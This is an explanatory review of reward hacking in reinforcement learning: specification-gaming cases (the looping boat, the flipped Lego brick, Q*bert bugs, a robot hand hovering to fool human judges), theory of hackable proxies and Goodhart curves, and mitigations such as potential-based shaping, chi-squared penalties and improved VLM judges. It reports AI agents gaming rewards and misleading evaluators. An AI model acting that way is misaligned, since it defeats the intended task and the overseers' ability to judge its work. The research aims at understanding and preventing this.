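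Without a discount, how large the reward for finishing must be depends on the length of the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues limited episodes to 25,000 steps. An agent earning one point every 10 steps would collect 2,500 points in that time, so a finish that ended the episode would have to be worth roughly that much.

### Bonuses on the way to the goal

Designers often add rewards for partial progress because a reward for success alone gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent learned with DDPG, an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements. It received the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and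 their distances from the gripper, rather than pixels. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. With a reward of 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, the agent made no progress on the full task.

Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards. The agent could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having stacked it. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it, so height would indicate a grasp.

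While designing rewards for an arm that stacks bricks, Popov and colleagues at one point calculated the brick's height from the wrong reference point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm learned to raise that face by flipping the brick over, earning the grasping reward without the harder job of lifting and stacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions because people picture a stacked brick the right way up. Popov and colleagues give no score for the flipping agent, but the policies they eventually trained stacked the brick from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

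In a second failure, the agent held the brick and would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Some illustrative arithmetic suggests that this arm probably got stuck before it had maximised a tolerable reward, unlike the boat in its lagoon, which maximised the wrong one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring the end of the episode, holding the brick for ever is worth $0.25/0.01 = 25$. Going without reward for 10 steps and then having the brick stacked for good is worth $0.99^{10} \times 100 \approx 90$, so stacking was worth far more under the written reward. But if a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards, an attempt is only worthwhile when it succeeds more than about 28% of the time. An agent that is still learning will succeed less often than that, so holding on to the brick is its better choice.

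An older example shows more plainly how an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, using information about the system's state rather than images. They first rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

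Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step except the last, into the goal, which earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so moving forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this until it has more points than it could get by reaching the goal.

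### Bonuses that cannot reward circling

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which would normally be higher nearer the goal. A step from $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns, in addition to the ordinary reward,

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

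In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials might be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns $-1 + 3 = 2$ points, but a step back now loses $1 + 3 = 4$. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any route, with or without discounting. Over $n$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

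because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an agent that circles for ever, $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. For an agent that finishes, the total is also $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided that the designer sets the potential to zero where the episode ends. The bonus therefore depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does afterwards. Circling and finishing each gain or lose the same amount, and whichever was better before is still better.

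Klassen derives the general result from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the original task gives the equation for the task with the bonus, so the value of every policy $\pi$ becomes $V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, which is useful because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Other bonuses are not always harmful. The full set of shaping rewards in the Lego experiments was not potential-based, because it rewarded the arm for remaining in a stage, yet agents learned to stack with it. Each stage gave more reward per step than the one before, so an agent with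 enough time left gained by moving on.

A potential-based bonus mainly affects the early part of training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that an agent with this bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with action values set from the potential. The designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess about which states are good, which the agent can revise with experience.

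This makes the method safe, but it also means that potential-based shaping preserves bad objectives as well as good ones. If such a bonus for progress around the course is added to the loop calculation above, finishing must still be worth more than 71 points to beat looping. In CoastRunners, the score itself favoured the lagoon, so staying there would have remained the best policy even with the bonus. To change that, the designers would have had to write a reward for finishing first.

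The guarantee also applies to the best policy, not necessarily the one that training finds. A potential based on straight-line distance could lead an inexperienced agent into a dead end in a maze, and training might end before the agent learns the way out. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which would make learning easy, but this is what the agent is trying to learn, so in practice designers estimate it. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step loses a point, one estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

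Learning from images adds a difficulty, because someone has to calculate the potential from the state. A simulator can supply a brick's position directly, but Popov and colleagues point out that measuring it on a real robot takes extra equipment. An inaccurate potential that depends only on the state does not change the best policy, but it may guide the agent poorly.

Designers can sometimes avoid shaping by changing where episodes begin. Popov and colleagues started some episodes at random points along the movements of a controller they had already trained. The plain reward for stacking was then enough for every agent to learn the task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. There was no grasping bonus to exploit, but the method required a controller or human demonstrator that could already do the task.

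### Bugs in the simulator

A reward can also go wrong because the environment does not behave as its designers assumed, as in the second exploit that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in Q*bert. The network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit.

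The exploit was unreliable. Each evaluation run began with up to 30 random idle moves, and the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 runs. Of the three networks trained on Q*bert with the standard settings, the best averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best network's average is about what one would expect if eight runs reached nearly a million points and the rest added almost nothing, so it greatly overstates the score of a typical game.

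The size of the exploit's score had little effect on training. The evolution strategy ranks its copies, so a first-place copy has the same influence whether it scores a million or much less. To persist, the exploit had to put copies near the top of the ranking repeatedly.

Krakovna and colleagues describe another bug, in which a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that similar failures could happen outside simulators, because the deeper fault is a false assumption about the environment, and real systems rest on such assumptions too. The designers of a system that optimises traffic might assume, without stating it, that the software routing the traffic has no security holes. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the sliding robot is only an analogy for that danger, and physics would stop a real robot from moving the same way.

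A sandboxed simulator keeps the reward out of the agent's reach, but an agent in the real world might change the reward itself. For example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Correcting the simulator's physics would not prevent this.

### How much the cases prove

The famous cases are weaker evidence about deep reinforcement learning from pixels than their popularity suggests:

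| Case | Input | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners lagoon | Unknown | Reinforcement learning | 20% above human players on average |
| Q*bert, baiting the enemy | Pixels | Evolution | No separate score |
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | Pixels | Evolution | Nearly a million points, but a low score in 22 of 30 runs |
| Lego, flipped brick | Joint and brick measurements | Reinforcement learning | No separate score |

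No row combines pixels with reinforcement learning. This probably matters little for the basic point, because the faults were in the reward or the game and would have existed whatever input the agent received. It matters more for predicting how readily a particular kind of agent will find an exploit. A method that scores whole episodes without discounting can favour a loop that a DQN agent would value much less.

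The broader record has a similar limitation. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Krakovna announced a list of cases that combined several earlier lists, and invited readers to submit more. The list includes both reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms. Krakovna calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and restricts it to clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. By that test, the Seaquest network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved would not qualify, because it exploited nothing. It earned a few points by diving to the bottom and firing left and right until it ran out of oxygen.

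In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing more than 70 examples as well as cases in human systems. The examples are strong evidence that the problem occurs across many tasks and algorithms, but they don't show how often. People report failures such as a boat that circles in flames, but not the thousands of training runs in which nothing odd happened, so a longer list may only mean that more people are looking. To estimate how often agents exploit a reward, researchers have to count the uneventful runs too, and score every run on the intended task with a measure that the agent never receives.

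Some strange strategies are what designers hope for. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. AlphaGo's reward was correctly specified, so the surprise was welcome. Chrabaszcz and colleagues likewise present the Q*bert bug as an achievement of their algorithm. A training method that discouraged unusual strategies in general might have prevented the flipped brick, but it could also have kept AlphaGo from finding Move 37.

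## When is a proxy reward safe to optimise, and do more capable agents exploit it more?

The designers of the boat-racing and brick-stacking agents found the faults in their rewards only after training. They could have avoided this with a proxy reward that never rises when the agent gets worse at the task. Very few proxies meet that standard, so researchers have also studied how far an agent can optimise an imperfect one before it does harm, and whether more capable agents do more harm.

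### A strict standard

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability relative to a set of policies. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ and a true reward $R$ are hackable on the set if a change from some policy $\pi$ in it to another, $\pi'$, raises the proxy return and lowers the true one:

$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) < J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi'),$$

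where $J$ is the expected return. Otherwise they are unhackable. A change that raises one return and leaves the other where it was does not count against the proxy.

Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise that return. An equivalent reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For example, designers get an equivalent reward if they double every value of the true reward or add a potential-based bonus to it.

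Suppose an agent always faces the same situation and has two actions, A and B. Any proxy is then trivial, equivalent or hackable. If the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, an agent that picks A with probability $p$ gets an average true reward of $p$ per step. A proxy that gives 5 for A and 2 for B averages $2 + 3p$, which rises and falls with the true reward, so it is equivalent even though both its values are wrong. A proxy that gives 2 for A and 5 for B averages $5 - 3p$. Lowering $p$ from 0.8 to 0.3 raises this proxy from 2.6 to 4.1 but cuts the true reward from 0.8 to 0.3, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 3 for both actions is trivial because it averages 3 whatever $p$ is.

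Skalse and colleagues prove that, unless the designer restricts the agent's policies, a proxy that leaves out some details of the task must also contradict it in some cases. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions greater than one. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it. The set of all policies that choose actions according to the current state meets this condition.

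The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. One can picture each reward function as an arrow in the space of these visit counts, pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the arrows of two non-trivial rewards point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An open set leaves room for small changes in every possible direction, so it contains a policy that makes this change.

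Ruling out bad policies does not help much. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

### Where safe proxies exist

The theorem may not apply to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that decides which of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen) to clean. Each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though their true reward is 2.

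Rounding rewards can be as risky as leaving something out. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen.

The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. One of them rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1. PPO trains this kind of policy, which assigns a probability to every action.

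Skalse and colleagues also state that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. The two-action example contradicts this, because the true reward has no such partner when the only policies are "always A" and "always B". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even the corrected result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and a designer still has to find it.

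The definition is probably too strict to serve as a practical test. A single pair of policies ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and true rewards makes the proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return as hacking, although Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

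Agents that practise inside a learned model, as DreamerV3 does, face a similar problem even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on any policy set containing an open set, a learned model and the real environment will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper also bounds the size of these disagreements. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns run up to 100. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the next-state probability, the bound allows one policy to return up to about 50 points more than another in the model and up to about 50 points less in the real environment. At 0.01%, the bound is about 1 point each way. These are worst cases for finite environments, and a typical model may do far better.

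### Why the true return rises and then falls

Skalse and colleagues' theorem establishes that a reversal exists, but not when an agent will encounter it. Often, the true return rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Researchers link this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern using the geometry of visit counts.

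The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. An agent that increases the proxy return as steeply as possible first moves in a straight line through the interior. This raises both returns if the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest is less than 90° from the direction in which the true return rises fastest. Eventually the agent reaches a side of the solid, because no probability can exceed 1 or fall below 0. It then moves along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, which may lower the true return.

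For example, an agent might repeatedly make two independent yes-or-no choices. Let $x$ and $y$ be its probabilities of choosing yes on the first and second, so that its policy is a point in a square. The true return is $2x - y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$. Raising $x$ increases both, but raising $y$ increases the proxy while lowering the true return. The directions in which the two increase fastest are about 53° apart.

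The agent starts by saying yes to each choice with probability 0.5, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the true return is 0.5. Optimising the proxy moves it to $(1, 0.75)$, where the true return is 1.25. The agent now always says yes to the first choice, so it can raise the proxy only by saying yes more often to the second. When it reaches $(1, 1)$, the proxy has risen from 2.75 to 3, but the true return has fallen to 1. Saying yes more often to the second choice reduced the true return from the start, but the larger gain from the first choice initially outweighed that loss.

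Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer must know an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde{R} \rVert,$$

where $\lVert\tilde{R}\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, counting only directions in which the agent can move. The left-hand side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. Once it is this low, some reward function within the angle $\theta$ would fall if training continued.

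In the square, the proxy's arrow has length 2.24, so the agent gains 2.24 per unit of distance in the interior. It gains 1 per unit along the wall. With $\theta = 53°$ the threshold is 1.79, so training stops at the wall, where the true return peaks. If the designer could bound the angle at 26°, the threshold would be 0.98 and training would continue to the corner. Continuing would be correct, because every reward function within 26° of this proxy assigns a positive value to saying yes to the second choice.

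The rule protects against the worst reward function that the bound allows, so it can sacrifice reward unnecessarily. If the proxy in the square were exactly right, a designer who could only bound the angle at 53° would still stop at the wall and give up the last 0.25 points. Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 cells and random environments of up to 512 states. It prevented the drop every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

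Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect pervasive, although by this count about four in five experiments did not show it. None of the experiments used images or a neural network. The researchers solved each environment with an exact method at varying levels of optimisation pressure, so their curves do not follow one agent through training. The early-stopping rule would also be hard to apply to an agent that plays from pixels, because someone would have to estimate its visit counts from sample runs. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer's bound on the angle is too small.

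### Do stronger agents exploit more?

If the harm appears late in the climb, an agent that climbs further should do more of it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents of different capability on faulty rewards that they had written themselves. They used four environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars on a highway, using the positions and speeds of those cars and their neighbours.
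- In a simulation of COVID-19 based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day, using test results.
- In a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river, using raw pixels.

Riverraid is therefore the only one of the four that uses images.

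Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three kinds of fault. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. For each proxy, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
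|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
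| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden drop came when average speed replaced commute time as the reward. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars from the slip road, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars on the highway and one merging car all travel at 25 metres per second. If the merging car stops instead and the others speed up to 30, the average rises from 25 to 27, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

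In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it was arguably good policy under the proxy. The true reward also included political cost, which was high because the restrictions came before the public could see signs of an outbreak.

The researchers tested other forms of capability in one environment each. In the traffic simulator, they varied how coarsely the agent's accelerations were rounded. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy roughly constant. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy barely changed. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.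 The table lists no harm for this proxy because it records the effect of network size, not training time.

Riverraid is also useful because it combines reinforcement learning with pixel observations, which none of the famous cases of reward hacking clearly does. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, some found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. These agents earned a high reward without flying anywhere. But the larger networks mostly flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score, so greater capability helped here.

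Four environments are enough to show that a more capable agent sometimes earns less true reward, and that the change can come without warning, but not how often this happens. Pan and colleagues chose the faults, so the same rate of harmful proxies, five out of nine, should not be expected elsewhere. Three of those five, and three of the four sudden drops, come from the same traffic simulator.

The glucose result also depends on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin priced at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. It would be a success for someone who put health first.

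The only evidence for agents that learn from images comes from one game, in which longer training did harm but larger networks did not. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that hacking worsens with capability because stronger optimisation finds more of the behaviours that a simplified reward does not distinguish, but they do not test this on agents that learn from images.

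### Proxies that are right about ordinary behaviour

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. Across 30 runs of each policy, proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower after training than near the start.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in terms of the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the task under behaviour they can already imagine. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, since they rarely stop on a slip road indefinitely. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward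 is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because an agent that optimises an imperfect proxy and ends up mediocre is hacking only if it does worse than the base policy. It also excludes proxies that were never plausible, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It can cover learned rewards, including those a network computes from images, if they are accurate on the behaviour that supplied their training data.

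The definition suggests a remedy, which is to keep the agent near the behaviour for which the proxy is reliable. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on each state and action, and let $J$ now be the average reward under those shares. The difference between two policies' shares can be measured by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

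Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if $\pi$ never does anything that the base policy never does,

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, a policy that improves the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1 must improve the true reward by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 4 the bound is −0.25, so the improvement in the proxy no longer guarantees anything.

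They therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between action probabilities. Comparing actions can miss the problem in a long task. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, yet it drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

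The chi-squared measure also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in some situation and the new policy spends half its time there, the KL divergence is about 2.8, whereas $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 16.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In their glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises cost, whereas Pan and colleagues did the reverse. The numbers below are median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

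| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in the traffic and glucose simulations. The chi-squared penalty prevented this and recovered about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in both. In the pandemic simulation it recovered only about 11%, perhaps because much better policies behave very differently from the base policy. The agents in these four environments did not learn from camera images. Each penalised result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who cannot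 measure the true reward could not identify that way. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it requires the correlation $r$, which the designer would have to estimate.

### When the reference policy is poor

A penalty for leaving the base policy is less useful if that policy is bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) studied this case in the same four environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, then collects preferences between the agent's runs and the reference policy's runs. A network learns a correction to the proxy from these preferences. The training objective favours lowering the reward for behaviour that loses a comparison over raising it for behaviour that wins, and it leaves the proxy unchanged where it already ranks the runs correctly. The agent then trains on the corrected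 reward, and the cycle repeats.

Policies trained on the repaired rewards did better than those trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, although in the traffic environment the advantage over the competing methods was not statistically significant. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. The results are averages over only three training runs.

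The comparisons were simulated from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than collected from people. Human judges would find some of them difficult. A glucose run has 5,760 five-minute steps, so a judge would have to compare two twenty-day records of a patient's treatment. Repairing the reward did not always remove the Goodhart curve. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually declined in the glucose simulation.

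## What goes wrong when the reward is itself judged from images?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could compute their comparisons from a true reward because a simulator supplied it. For a real robot, or for a task that nobody knows how to put into code, a person or another network has to judge images of what the agent did. Any error in that judgement becomes part of the written reward, and the agent can learn to exploit it.

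### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without giving them the programmed reward. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to assign a number $\hat{r}$ to each observation and action. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the totals for the two clips:

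$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks clip 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's output, and people compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

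In one of these experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Krakovna and colleagues recount in their DeepMind article that it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging the clips. A single camera gives little information about depth. The reward model may have learned the human choices perfectly well, but those choices were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have repeated the mistake, while a second camera might have exposed it.

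A reward model can also generalise badly from correct choices. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* by freezing fully trained reward models and using them to train new agents from scratch. In some games, the new agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score did not. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent kept moving towards a key without picking it up. In ordinary training, comparisons of the agent's latest clips can correct such an error, but a frozen model is not updated with new comparisons.

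### Vision-language models as judges

Human comparisons take time, and each new task needs its own. Many robotics researchers now use a vision-language model (VLM) instead, since one model can judge many tasks. A VLM is a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a video. Researchers give it a recording of the robot and a written instruction, and use its answer as the reward.

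Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models of this kind to score a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Their main difficulty was that large collections of robot videos mostly show successes. They created failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. Training their smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

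They then used the larger model, RoboReward 8B, to train a real robot arm on two tasks. For comparison, they trained it with rewards from a person and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
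| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Some of Gemini's errors would be obvious to a person. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed, and to another in which the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. It gave only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

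False positives like these can let an agent earn reward for something easier than the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task using only a VLM's yes-or-no judgments. The VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

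Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction given to the VLM before training starts. They cut a few expert demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and a person labels whether the task is complete in each. A second VLM proposes new wordings, and the search keeps a wording if it improves

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

On a can-moving task, the VLM accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips when given the original instruction. With the best new wording, it accepted none, but it recognised only 68.8% of the finished clips, down from 100%. Under the formula, removing the false positives raised the score by 0.261, while missing almost a third of the successes lowered it by 0.003. This is a sensible trade for reinforcement learning, because an agent can still learn from the successes that the VLM recognises. In simulated tests, agents trained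 with the new wordings generally did better than those trained with the originals. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20% higher after around 100 episodes.

The zero false-positive rate applies to the clips that Gumbsch and colleagues used for the search. All of these came from correct attempts, so none showed the robot competently handling the wrong object.

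Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They trained their own model, Robometer, on over a million videos, including failures. It estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame, and it also learned to choose which of two videos better follows an instruction. Robometer predicts this preference directly by processing both videos together, whereas Christiano and colleagues' formula compares the summed rewards of two clips. In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

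### Can a low error guarantee a good policy?

Developers usually test a reward model on stored episodes before they train an agent with it. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on stored episodes and the performance of the agent trained with it. But Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, which is the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible return.

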